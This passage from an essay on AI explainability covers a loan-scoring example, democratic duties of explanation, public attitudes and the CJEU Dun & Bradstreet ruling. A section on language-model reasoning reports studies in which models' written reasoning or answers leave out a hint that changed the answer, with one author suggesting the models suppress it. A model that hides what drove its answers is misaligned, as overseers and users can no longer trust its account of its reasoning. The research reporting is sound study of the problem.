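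Of the 6,778 scored defences, 18.2 per cent failed on at least one point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8 per cent of cases and Llama 3.3 in 50.6 per cent, while the other seven models failed in 1.0 to 12.8 per cent. Failed defences usually lacked enough support, often because the model began to hedge when questioned. Irrelevant answers were very rare, and models contradicted themselves outright or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1 per cent of cases.

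The models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than the justifications they gave to readers, by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. More importantly, the reasoning and the justifications relied on different types of argument in about 20 to 42 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning but 16 per cent of the justifications. Someone who read only the justifications would therefore overestimate how often the models had decided by weighing consequences.

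The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers had to leave out GPT-5.4's reasoning because it was encrypted, and they had only summaries of Claude's and Gemini's. Models defending their reasoning could also see more text than models defending their justification, which may explain some of the small advantage. Claude judged its own answers, though GPT-5.4 also judged them and failed them at a similar rate. The scoring also counts a qualified answer as weaker even when the qualification is warranted. Conceding to a good objection could be the right thing to do when talking with a refused applicant.

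The study gives good evidence that models can usually argue competently for a moral verdict. It does not show that the verdicts were right, since defences of opposite verdicts could both score well. If the lender asked a language model to justify the formula's refusals, the model would have to supply its own reasons, because it took no part in the decision. The lender would then have to decide whether it accepts those reasons and will act on them in other cases. For example, if the letter says that late payments count because they show carelessness with money, the lender should stop counting payments that were late because of a bank error.

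## Democratic understanding: what citizens need in order to govern the use of AI

The refused applicant might be satisfied if the lender stopped counting payments that a bank's mistake had delayed. A voter could still ask whether the law should let lenders score people this way at all and, if so, which lenders may do it and what data they may use. Citizens need democratic understanding to settle such questions, although no single citizen needs all of it.

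### From a lender to a benefits office

The voter's questions are more urgent when a public body makes the decision. Suppose a benefits office offers interest-free loans to people in hardship, and uses the lender's formula and 0.80 threshold to decide who gets one. The office refuses a loan to the applicant who scored 0.3.

A customer turned down by one bank can try another, but an applicant for benefits has only one office to go to. That office also spends public money and acts in the name of citizens who will never apply. The applicant wants to know whether the office had the right facts, applied its rule properly and will hear an appeal, while citizens are entitled to know whether the office should have that rule.

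There is good reason to ask. The formula rewards income and penalises debt, so it favours the people who need help least. Suppose the office's first 1,000 decisions look like this:

| Monthly income | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 euros | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| 2,000 euros or more | 600 | 500 | 83% |

The office may have applied its formula correctly in all 300 refusals, and nobody could see this pattern from their own refusal letter. The pattern is defensible, because the office can lend repaid money again and help more people over time. Citizens may disagree about whether this outweighs need, but they can't judge it unless they know the office made this choice.

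Citizens can also have a complaint when the applicant has none. Suppose a manager introduced the formula without legal authority, and the office used it to refuse someone who had lied about their income. That person has little to complain about, but the manager still made a decision that belonged to the public.

### Lazar's argument for a duty to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who govern through computational systems owe explanations primarily to the political community, and not only to the individuals they decide about. The argument can be set out in six steps:

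1. People who use computational systems to shape others' lives exercise power over them, and some of them govern.
2. Such power is, on the face of it, in tension with individual liberty, equality between citizens and a community's control over its own affairs.
3. A good enough purpose can outweigh these objections. To remove them, the powerful must also follow fair and limited procedures (legitimacy) and have the right to exercise the power (authority), which in the case of governing comes from democratic authorisation.
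4. When the stakes are high, governing power has legitimacy and authority only if the people who authorise it can find out whether it does.
5. They can find out only if the powerful can explain how they reach decisions and who makes them.
6. Those who govern through computational systems therefore owe explanations to the political community.

Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution works. The benefits office clearly does this. Lazar thinks social media companies also do it when they police speech, and doubts that users' consent to the terms of service gives the companies the right to do so. One reason is that the data people share can reveal things about others who never consented. Another is that people lose too much by staying offline for it to be a reasonable alternative.

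The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Lazar supports it with a story about a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. Lazar argues that because the constable cannot prove the appointment, the order gives you no reason to obey, and the town has failed to give its constables authority.

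The argument holds even if, as someone might object, the appointment was valid and merely impossible to prove. It can rest on the weaker claim that citizens cannot hold officials to limits if they cannot tell when officials have crossed them. Lazar counts accountability as part of legitimacy, so this claim is enough to establish a duty to explain.

The duty only requires the office to be able to explain its decisions if citizens ask, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. It doesn't have to write to every citizen about every loan, and an account of the whole system will often help them more than an account of one case. Citizens need to know which rules the office applies, what data it relies on, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether an equally good model would have given quite different results. They also need a trail of authorisation that leads from each decision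 back to the public. The office can provide all of this without tracing the calculations inside a neural network.

In the Australian welfare case, for example, Lazar reports that a class action showed that the government had no right to apply the income-averaging rule.

### Pamuk's case against the usual explanations

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk agrees that governments must explain their algorithms, but argues that popular kinds of explanation can leave citizens more dependent. Pamuk examines technical transparency and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a decision.

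A counterfactual helps people get what they want, but it also gives the state more power over them. Officials or their software choose which change to mention, and the person can't examine the reasons behind it. If the benefit is essential, the person has little choice but to comply. One of Pamuk's examples is an American policy, announced in March 2025, of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. According to news reports, the government revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. Telling students which phrases to avoid would help some of them keep their visas but also teach them to censor themselves. They still wouldn't know how officials had defined support for terrorism, or how many mistaken revocations the government was willing to accept.

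The hardship fund has a milder form of the same problem. The office could accurately tell the refused applicant that it would have approved the loan if debt took 5 per cent of their income instead of 60. But an applicant who met that condition would no longer be in hardship. This counterfactual attributes the refusal only to the applicant's debt, when it also resulted from the office's decision to predict repayment.

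Caseworkers set conditions too, but Pamuk points out that people can argue with a caseworker. People who change their behaviour to suit an algorithm also make its predictions more accurate, which makes it harder to reform. These are reasons for the office to offer other explanations too, but they don't justify withholding counterfactuals, since Pamuk accepts that counterfactuals widen what people can achieve.

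Technical transparency means disclosing details such as a model's architecture, its parameters and the influence of each input. Most citizens cannot interpret these, and neither can many officials, so both depend on experts. Governments often hire these experts from the private companies that built the systems. The experts then decide what to simplify, what to leave out and what counts as bias, although nobody elected them and existing forms of accountability hardly apply to them.

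Pamuk instead proposes a *system-level justification*, in which the officials responsible for a system defend it in public. They explain why it optimises a particular measure, how well it does so and how it distributes benefits and burdens, and they connect these choices to political values. The benefits office would have to explain why it predicts repayment instead of need, and why it refuses half of its poorest applicants. Citizens could debate these answers without knowing what log-odds are.

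The best evidence for this approach comes from the UK. When the pandemic forced the government to cancel school-leaving exams in 2020, it used an algorithm to predict grades from each school's past results, students' rankings within their school and earlier exam results. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government said it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to past averages, so the public could connect these aims with the results. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

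Pamuk also uses this case to argue against Lazar. The algorithm had proper authorisation, followed rules and didn't discriminate on any legally protected ground, yet the public judged it unfair. Pamuk concludes that checking a system against existing standards is not enough, because citizens are entitled to set the standards.

This criticism is only partly fair. Equally good students at different schools could get different grades, which arguably breaks Lazar's rule that like cases deserve like treatment. Lazar also wants officials to publish their value judgements so that citizens can object. But Pamuk is right that citizens could want to abolish a system even if it passed every procedural test. The case is weaker evidence that official explanations lead to accountability, since the grades alone might have been enough to start protests.

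### Which reasons officials may give

A public defence has to appeal to some standard, and citizens disagree about standards. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) gives the example of a bank that has refused someone a loan. The bank might defend its credit score by citing the past success of its machine learning methods, or even divine providence, and the customer might reject either defence. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the customer's always do, anyone with unusual views could condemn even the most carefully designed system.

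Binns proposes to settle such disputes by *public reason*, the idea in political philosophy that rules must be justifiable by principles that all reasonable people could accept despite their other disagreements. Complaints must meet this standard as well as decisions. For example, someone whom landlords used to favour because of their religion has no valid complaint when a new scoring system stops favouring them.

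On this view, citizens may decide that an organisation has failed to justify a result if it can say only that a neural network produced it. But Binns adds that the goal a system serves sometimes matters more than how it reaches its outputs.

Public reason would rule out some defences of the hardship fund's formula, but reasonable people could accept at least two: "help those in greatest need" and "lend where the money will come back, so that the fund lasts". Pamuk objects that Binns leaves too little room for politics and makes citizens passive recipients of justifications. The example supports this objection, because somebody still has to choose between the two reasons, and in a democracy citizens should have a say in that choice.

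### Explanations that people can learn and reuse

Even a good justification is of little use if people have to learn everything again for each new system. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that explanations should come in forms that people can "learn and reuse over time". Most people know roughly how a court judgment or a planning notice works because they have seen others like it. Abiri wants the rules for AI systems to become familiar in the same way.

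This requires a plain-language rulebook for each important system, with stable terms and categories. A log should record what changes, why, and when the change takes effect. If the office changed its threshold, it would announce this in advance and explain the reason in terms of the fund's stated purpose. All of this should be in one public register with a predictable layout, short summaries for most readers and more detail for campaigners and researchers. Under Abiri's test, ordinary people must be able to find the rules, understand what the system is doing in their lives and predict its results well enough to act.

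Abiri, unlike Lazar, uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power is being exercised rightfully, which can be mistaken. Abiri cites a study in China in which the outward forms of law, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people see even online censorship as more legitimate. A tidy register might likewise make a bad system more acceptable without improving it. Because of this danger, Abiri also calls for public authorship of the rules and a credible way to challenge them.

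### From individual complaints to collective challenges

People can challenge a single decision or the system behind it. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues explored this difference in *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) by interviewing 14 experts on AI regulation and design from European universities and public institutions. The experts sorted 40 cards that named ways of explaining or contesting decisions. They then discussed an algorithm that France's family benefits agency uses to detect fraud, taking the viewpoints of both the agency and a fictional claimant it had flagged.

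People can contest decisions individually, by challenging a decision about their own case, or collectively, by acting together against a pattern of decisions or the policy behind it, for example through a class action. One expert described collective contestation as turning personal issues into "general matters and public fights". The experts thought that individual challenges mainly serve individual interests and seldom change a system, and that collective challenges have not been explored enough in EU law. They also doubted that a description of how a system works could start a political debate, because it doesn't show that the system is justified.

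The study draws useful distinctions and gives insight into how specialists think. It is not evidence of what claimants want or which challenges succeed, since no claimants took part, and the researchers found some of the experts through their own networks.

People have to discover that they have something in common before they can act together. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) addresses this problem for AI in public services. It defines transparency as meaningful when it is technically possible to provide, relates to people's own experience and gives them a way to bring about change. Whether transparency is meaningful can depend on who is asking for it. Many individuals find freedom-of-information requests baffling, for example, but a committed group can use one to get and interpret the records it cares about.

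One of their examples comes from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Its design kept workers from sharing information about the people who commissioned the tasks. Outsiders built a tool called Turkopticon that let workers report bad treatment, and the reports helped them press together for better jobs. Refused applicants to the hardship fund could similarly learn from each other by comparing letters, but this would be much easier if the office published approval rates by income.

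### What the public says it wants

Surveys give mixed evidence on how much people care about understanding AI systems. Nussberger and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, found that people valued interpretability most when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But in those same conditions, they preferred accuracy if they could not have both.

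Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, measured both trust in government and people's sense of control. People in the UK read short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services, some run by people and some using AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust but lowered the sense of control, so a government that measured only trust could miss a loss of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions instead stressed that officials could not assess the system, that they could not easily stop using it, or that there was no way to challenge it. These are reactions to brief descriptions, and long experience of a service might change them.

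Averages can also hide the views of the people most affected. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) describes a survey about AI in welfare systems that presented 36 trade-offs, in which decisions came one to six weeks sooner but were 5 to 30 per cent less accurate. Across all the trade-offs, welfare claimants were more averse to AI than other people. A benefits office that followed average opinion would mostly be following the views of people who are not affected by its mistakes.

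*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites several studies which found that people's trust in AI depends on their trust in the institution using it.

### Whether citizens can rely on experts

If people care about accuracy, perhaps they can leave the rest to experts. Most patients take medicines without knowing how they work, because they trust doctors and regulators. Citizens have limited time, and it seems unreasonable to expect them to study every algorithm a government uses.

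Lazar replies that such trust is reasonable in medicine because there are controlled trials, patients have good reason to trust doctors, and doctor and patient share an interest. Government, Lazar argues, often lacks these conditions. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in custody because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right. The reply doesn't cover every case. A benefits office could run a trial comparing two ways to remind people about appointments, and citizens could reasonably leave the details to specialists. But no trial can show whether a hardship fund should favour the neediest applicants or those most likely to repay.

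Pamuk also raises the problem of who selects and checks the experts. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county has been unusually open, publishing much of its data and commissioning outside evaluations and an ethics study, but researchers who studied the system still disagree about whether it is biased. Its designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, which staff had reduced only because they distrusted the system, and another critic argued that it discriminates against the poor.

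The experts disagree, so citizens who want to trust them would have to decide which ones to trust. More data might settle some of this dispute, but part of it is about what counts as unfair, and expertise in statistics gives nobody special authority on that. Pamuk thinks county officials should have defended their goals and trade-offs in a public forum accessible to the affected families.

Pamuk's own proposal still needs experts to check that the officials' figures are true. People can depend on experts sensibly, as they do with medicines. A patient needn't know any chemistry to know that a public regulator, not the manufacturer, approves a drug and can withdraw it. Citizens similarly need to know who appointed and paid the reviewers of an AI system, what the reviewers were allowed to see, whether they could publish criticism, and who can replace them. Reviewers can then report how often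 the system wrongly refuses people, while officials whom voters can remove decide how many wrong refusals are acceptable.

### What public documents must contain

Citizens need three documents about a system like this: a public register entry, so that they know the system exists; an impact assessment, written before the office adopts the system and updated afterwards; and a plain account of the system's purpose. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making already requires an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The contents below draw on what Lazar, Pamuk and Abiri ask for, and on gaps that Murray-Rust and colleagues point out, such as missing contract terms and missing plans for follow-up.

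| Document | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| Register entry | The responsible official, the legal power to use the system, the supplier and the contract terms on data, which decisions it affects, the current version and past changes, and where to challenge a decision or the rule itself |
| Impact assessment | Who gains and who loses, how often the system errs and for whom, the alternatives (including not using it), whom the office consulted and what changed as a result, who checked the figures, and how the office could stop using the system |
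| Plain account of purpose | What the system is for, what it predicts, the main factors, what the office may not use it for, and which trade-offs the office made and why |

Suppose tests on the hardship fund's applicants gave the same result as the lender's, so that 180 of the 300 people refused would have repaid. The plain account might then read:

> The hardship fund lends money to residents who cannot meet essential costs. We use a formula to estimate how likely each applicant is to repay, based on income, debt and late payments. We refuse anyone whose estimated chance is below 80 per cent, so that repayments can pay for new loans. As a result, we refuse half of applicants who earn under 2,000 euros a month, and one in six of those who earn more. We estimate that 60 per cent of the people we refuse would have repaid. We considered lending to those in greatest need first, but expected that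 this would empty the fund by October. We are not allowed to use the formula to decide on any other benefit. The council approved the formula in January and will vote in December on whether to keep it. Residents can comment at a public hearing in November.

A resident who has never heard of logistic regression could argue with this. They might ask for the evidence that the fund would run out by October, or propose a lower threshold for the poorest applicants. They could find out from the register entry which official to ask, and from the impact assessment who had checked the estimate of 60 per cent. The hearing and the vote matter as much as the figures, because without them residents could understand the rule and still have no way to change it.

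## When one account cannot suit everyone: completeness, simplicity and truth

An engineer who had to repair the hardship fund's formula would learn little from the office's plain account for residents, and most residents would learn little from the engineer's technical file. The qualities that make an account suit one reader can make it unsuitable for another, even when nobody is hiding anything, as here, and even if every record were public.

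### Completeness and comprehensibility

A complete explanation of a model's decision might consist of the whole model and all its training data, but Mattioli and colleagues point out that no person could make sense of it. Any explanation that people can understand has to leave things out, so it is only approximately correct. They think this is usually true even of accurate models simple enough to count as interpretable. The loan formula, for example, fits on one line but leaves out the past loans that gave late payments their weight of −0.5.

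Martens and colleagues observe that detail that helps developers may overwhelm end users, while a simplified version may not meet a regulator's needs. In one of their examples, a refused applicant receives a list of the 100 most important inputs, when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval. An engineer might find the list much more useful than the sentence about $200, for example if an input that ought to be irrelevant appears near the top. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) notes that an explanation can be faithful for one case without giving anyone enough information to control the model.

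Shortening an account also means deciding what matters. Suppose the lender's letter has room for only one reason. If the lender picks the input that lowered the score most compared with the average applicant, it will name the late payments. If it picks the input the applicant can change soonest, it will name debt. If it picks the input most likely to be wrong, it may name the income figure a clerk typed in. Each choice is honest, but someone who plans to reapply needs to hear about the debt, and someone who suspects a mistake needs to know which income the lender used.

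The lender can reduce this problem by putting a short account before a longer one, so that readers can stop when they know enough. But people who read only the short account still depend on the lender's choice of what to include in it, and it may be their only clue that the longer one contains something worth finding.

### Choosing a point of comparison

The attribution that compared the refused applicant with the average applicant is only one of several correct ones. The applicant might prefer a comparison with people who only just got a loan. Suppose these people earn 2,000 euros a month on average, spend 35 per cent of it on debt and have one late payment. Their average score is 1.4, just above the 1.386 needed for approval. Some of them have three late payments, like the refused applicant. Suppose this group also has an average score of 1.4, with an average income of 3,500 euros and a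 debt share of 45 per cent.

| Comparison group | Income | Debt | Late payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.40 | −0.60 | −1.25 | −2.25 |
| Barely approved applicants | +0.40 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.10 |
| Barely approved applicants with three late payments | −0.80 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −1.10 |

The applicant and the formula are the same in every row. Income counts against the applicant in the first row, because they earn less than the average applicant, but in their favour in the second, because they earn more than most people who barely pass. In the third row, everyone has three late payments, so these no longer help explain the refusal, and low income becomes the main reason for it.

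The first row suits a risk manager who wants to know why this person looks riskier than the lender's usual applicants. The second suits an applicant who asks why other people got a loan. The third suits an applicant who accepts that the late payments will stay on record and wants to know how others with the same record succeeded. Using a row to answer the wrong question can mislead. From the second row, the applicant might conclude that earning more would not help, although every extra 1,000 euros a month would add 0.8 to the score.

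Researchers have known for years that an explanation can change with the group used for comparison. *The Explanation Game* (2019) traced differences between several Shapley-based attribution methods to the reference group each one uses. *Do not explain without context* (2021) explained one credit score by comparing it first with all customers, then with those who had repaid, and then with those who had defaulted, and found that an input's importance depended on the group. The usual advice, which *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) also gives, is to choose the group that fits the question.

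Honest lenders can still give the same refused applicant different main reasons, depending on whom they compare the applicant with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who barely passed, the missed payments lowered the score most. When the comparison was with people who passed despite more similar payment histories, and who used 27 per cent of their credit on average, credit use became the main reason. The American Regulation B requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for some. Its official interpretations describe comparisons both with applicants at or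 just above the passing score and with all applicants. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give different main reasons while both following the guidance.

A credit analyst may want to know how much one item adds to what the rest of the record already shows. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of applicants who are otherwise alike and have a 10 per cent chance of defaulting. Learning how one of them uses revolving credit raises that person's chance to 20 per cent. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81, measures the evidence that the item adds. If a record lists the same missed payment twice, each entry has a value of zero, because it adds nothing once the analyst knows the other. Yet the missed payment may be the main reason the score fell, and an applicant would want to know about it.

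Stating the comparison prevents some of this confusion. "Your income is higher than that of most people we only just approve" is harder to misread than "your income counted in your favour". But the writer must still choose which comparison to use when a letter has room for only one.

### When a false account helps

Every row in the table is true, but Zhou and Danks argue that even a false account can sometimes make a system more intelligible. If understanding is valuable because it helps people reach their goals, a false belief that helps them can be an improvement. They mainly mean simplifications that omit irrelevant details. For instance, a slightly wrong description of a face recognition system need not hamper a user who never meets the conditions it gets wrong. It may even help if it fits better with what the user already expects. They still recommend truth as the default.

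In the loan case, for example, the lender could tell the applicant, "We approve people who have at most one late payment and spend at most half of their income on debt." This is false as a description of the formula, because it leaves out income. But anyone earning 2,500 euros a month who meets both conditions will score at least 1.5 and get the loan. The rule is easier to remember than the formula and gives the applicant a plan that works.

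The plan stops working if the applicant's pay falls to 2,000 euros. Someone with one late payment and half of that income going to debt scores 1.1, so the lender refuses the loan even though they followed the rule. The rule also makes it harder to contest an error. If a clerk types 2,050 instead of 2,500, an applicant who only just meets both conditions will score 1.14 instead of 1.5, and the lender will refuse the loan. An applicant who thinks income doesn't count has no reason to check that figure. An engineer who had learned the same rule would look for the fault in the wrong inputs.

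Zhou and Danks could reply that the applicant now has a different goal, so by their own test the false rule no longer makes the system more intelligible. That reply is consistent but of little help to the lender, which has to write the letter before it knows who will need to contest a decision. On their account, a falsehood is safe if it is wrong only about situations that the recipient never meets. But people usually contest a decision or repair a system because something unexpected has happened, which is when they are most likely to meet the situations that the falsehood gets wrong.

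The falsehood is often unnecessary. The lender could write, "At your present income, you would pass with one late payment and half of your income going to debt." This is true, almost as short, and shows that income matters. A short description of a large neural network will probably be wrong in some cases, but whoever writes it can state the cases in which it has proved accurate.

True statements can also mislead when combined with a reader's false beliefs. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) raises the possibility that some minimal explanations could therefore be treated as lies by omission. Suppose the lender writes only that three late payments lowered the score. The applicant may assume that the lender knows the bank was at fault and has decided that it makes no difference, and so may never send the evidence. Adding "we do not know why these payments were late" would make the letter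 longer but much more useful.

### Readable reasoning in language models

Simplifying an account of the loan formula does not change the formula. But many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so training them to make that reasoning easier to read can change how well they perform.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a model's solution to a grade-school maths problem was correct. When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, it began to solve each problem in several ways. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right, and people became slower and less accurate at judging them.

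The researchers then also rewarded the model for convincing a much smaller model, which they trained to tell correct solutions from deliberately misleading ones. The resulting solutions were as easy for people to check as those it wrote before the training, and more of them were correct. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained only for correctness solved about 80 per cent of the problems, compared with 60 per cent for the model trained on both. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

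Kim and Lee found a way to make solutions easier for a weaker model to check with almost no loss of accuracy, at least with small and rather old models. One model solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution. Together, the two models got 56.9 per cent of test problems right, compared with 57.0 per cent for the solver alone and 22.3 per cent for Kim and Lee's version of the earlier method. The researchers did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

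Kim and Lee count a rewritten solution as faithful if it has the same final answer as the original, even if the reasoning differs. That is good enough for a reader who wants to check the answer, but an engineer who wants to know where the solver went wrong may learn only about reasoning that the second model supplied.

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also be unfaithful. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates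 also depend on how they are measured, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. The keyword search is weak evidence of suppression, because an answer normally leaves out much of the reasoning. Whatever the cause, a developer who reads the reasoning will often find an influence that a user who reads only the answer would miss.

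Honest and readable reasoning may still not show which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut off a model's reasoning at each step and had the model finish it 50 times, to see how often it reached the same answer. One solution to a geometry problem contained two similar steps, each suggesting that there might be a mistake. The first did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent.

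In the main test, only 1.8 per cent of steps clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Language models that read the text were bad at finding these steps, and the best one without special training scored about a ninth of what was achievable. Training helped, but much less for correct solutions than for incorrect ones. In another test, on moral judgements, when Du and colleagues added a suggested answer to the question, the share of responses with at least one step that mattered fell from 58 to 15 per cent. A reader could therefore have followed every step of most responses and learned little about what determined the answer. The models that wrote the reasoning were small, and the judges were language models rather than people, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

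Checking one claim in a model's reasoning is easier than showing that all of it is faithful. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors listed as decisive in the reasoning and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as implied. If a language model's reasoning gave late payments as the grounds for refusing a loan, the lender could remove them from the application and run the model again. Developers could use the same comparison to train models to write more faithful reasoning.

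### The same explanation, read differently

Two people can also draw different conclusions from the same explanation. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food.

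The robots made the same moves. One displayed a reason for each move in ordinary language, another only announced the move ("I will move right"), and the last displayed only numbers. The numbers were estimates of how good each possible move was, but the researchers did not label them or tell participants what they meant.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. Overall, both groups favoured the robot that gave reasons, but they disagreed more about the other two. People without an AI background had about twice the students' odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that announced its moves, while the students had about 2.2 times the other group's odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot with numbers.

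Many students thought they could use the numbers to diagnose failures, even when they didn't know what the numbers meant. The numbers could show which move the robot rated highest, but not why. Some people without an AI background thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand its numbers. They also liked the plain announcements, which they saw as confirming that the robot was working steadily.

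The study measured impressions, not whether anyone could predict or repair a robot, and students probably differ from online workers in more than their knowledge of AI. But it is a good reason to test explanations also on people unlike their designers. A lender's engineers might approve of a letter that gives the probability as 0.574, without realising that some applicants will assume from the three decimal places that the calculation is right.

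### Whether such clashes are rare

Zhou and Danks acknowledge that someone might need several kinds of understanding that call for incompatible information, but they conjecture that this will rarely matter in practice. Their reasons are that users largely need the same information as affected people plus more, and engineers more still, and that people seldom have the goals of several groups at once.

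The loan attributions partly support them. The three rows of the table don't contradict one another, and anyone with the formula and the group averages can work out all three. So the lender could keep separate, true accounts for the engineer, the risk manager and the applicant.

But even compatible pieces of information can compete for a reader's attention. In the apartment-price experiment, seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting its large mistakes. Adding the information an engineer needs can leave a user with less practical understanding.

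The idea that information accumulates is also hard to reconcile with Zhou and Danks's defence of helpful falsehoods. An applicant who has learned the false rule about late payments and debt cannot simply add the formula to it, because the two contradict each other. The applicant would first have to find out that the rule was wrong.

Their point about goals is plausible, but an explanation usually has to serve more than one goal. The applicant may read the refusal letter today to plan a new application and read it again next month to prepare a complaint. A public register has to serve residents, journalists and engineers at once, even if each of them has only one goal.

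None of this shows that clashes are common. Zhou and Danks do not count them, and the experiments with robots and language models were not designed to. Their conjecture is more plausible when each reader can have a separate, true account than when one short text, such as a refusal letter, has to serve several purposes.

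## When explaining to one party harms another: secrecy, privacy, gaming and self-interest

The lender in the loan case publishes its formula, but real credit-scoring companies usually keep theirs secret. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that people in most countries can see their credit reports, but the agencies refuse to say how much each item counts. Even if such a company could write an explanation that suited the applicant perfectly, it might have reasons not to. The explanation could help competitors copy its model, reveal other customers' data, or let people raise their scores without becoming better borrowers. It might also show that the company had treated someone unfairly. Some of these reasons protect other people and some protect only the company, and an outsider often can't tell which are behind a refusal to explain.

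### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the data protection authority, which ordered the scoring company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

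The company had told her very little. It said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although she had lost the contract because of its assessment. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The company still disclosed nothing more, and Vienna's city council declined to enforce the decision because it thought the company had done enough. CK sued again.

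This time the court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed the data the company had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, how far CK's rights went.

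Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. On 27 February 2025, the Court held that this is a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, however complex the system is, so a company cannot meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail. The Court suggested that it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the good score that CK received, the company also had to explain the difference.

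If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR does not allow this. The Court left the dispute itself to the court in Vienna, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

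### What the ruling lets people understand

The ruling mainly serves practical understanding. The Court said the right exists so that people can give their point of view and contest the decision. To do that, they need to know which of their data counted and what would have changed the outcome. Even the lender in the loan case might have to do more than publish its formula, since many applicants could not understand it.

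Applicants also learn from the ruling whom to ask for an explanation, which is part of institutional understanding. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that a credit score is an automated decision if a lender relies on it decisively. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary on the 2025 ruling, therefore places the duty to explain on the scoring company. The applicant's right to this explanation already applies, whereas the right in Article 86 of the AI Act, read literally, does not yet bind any private lender.

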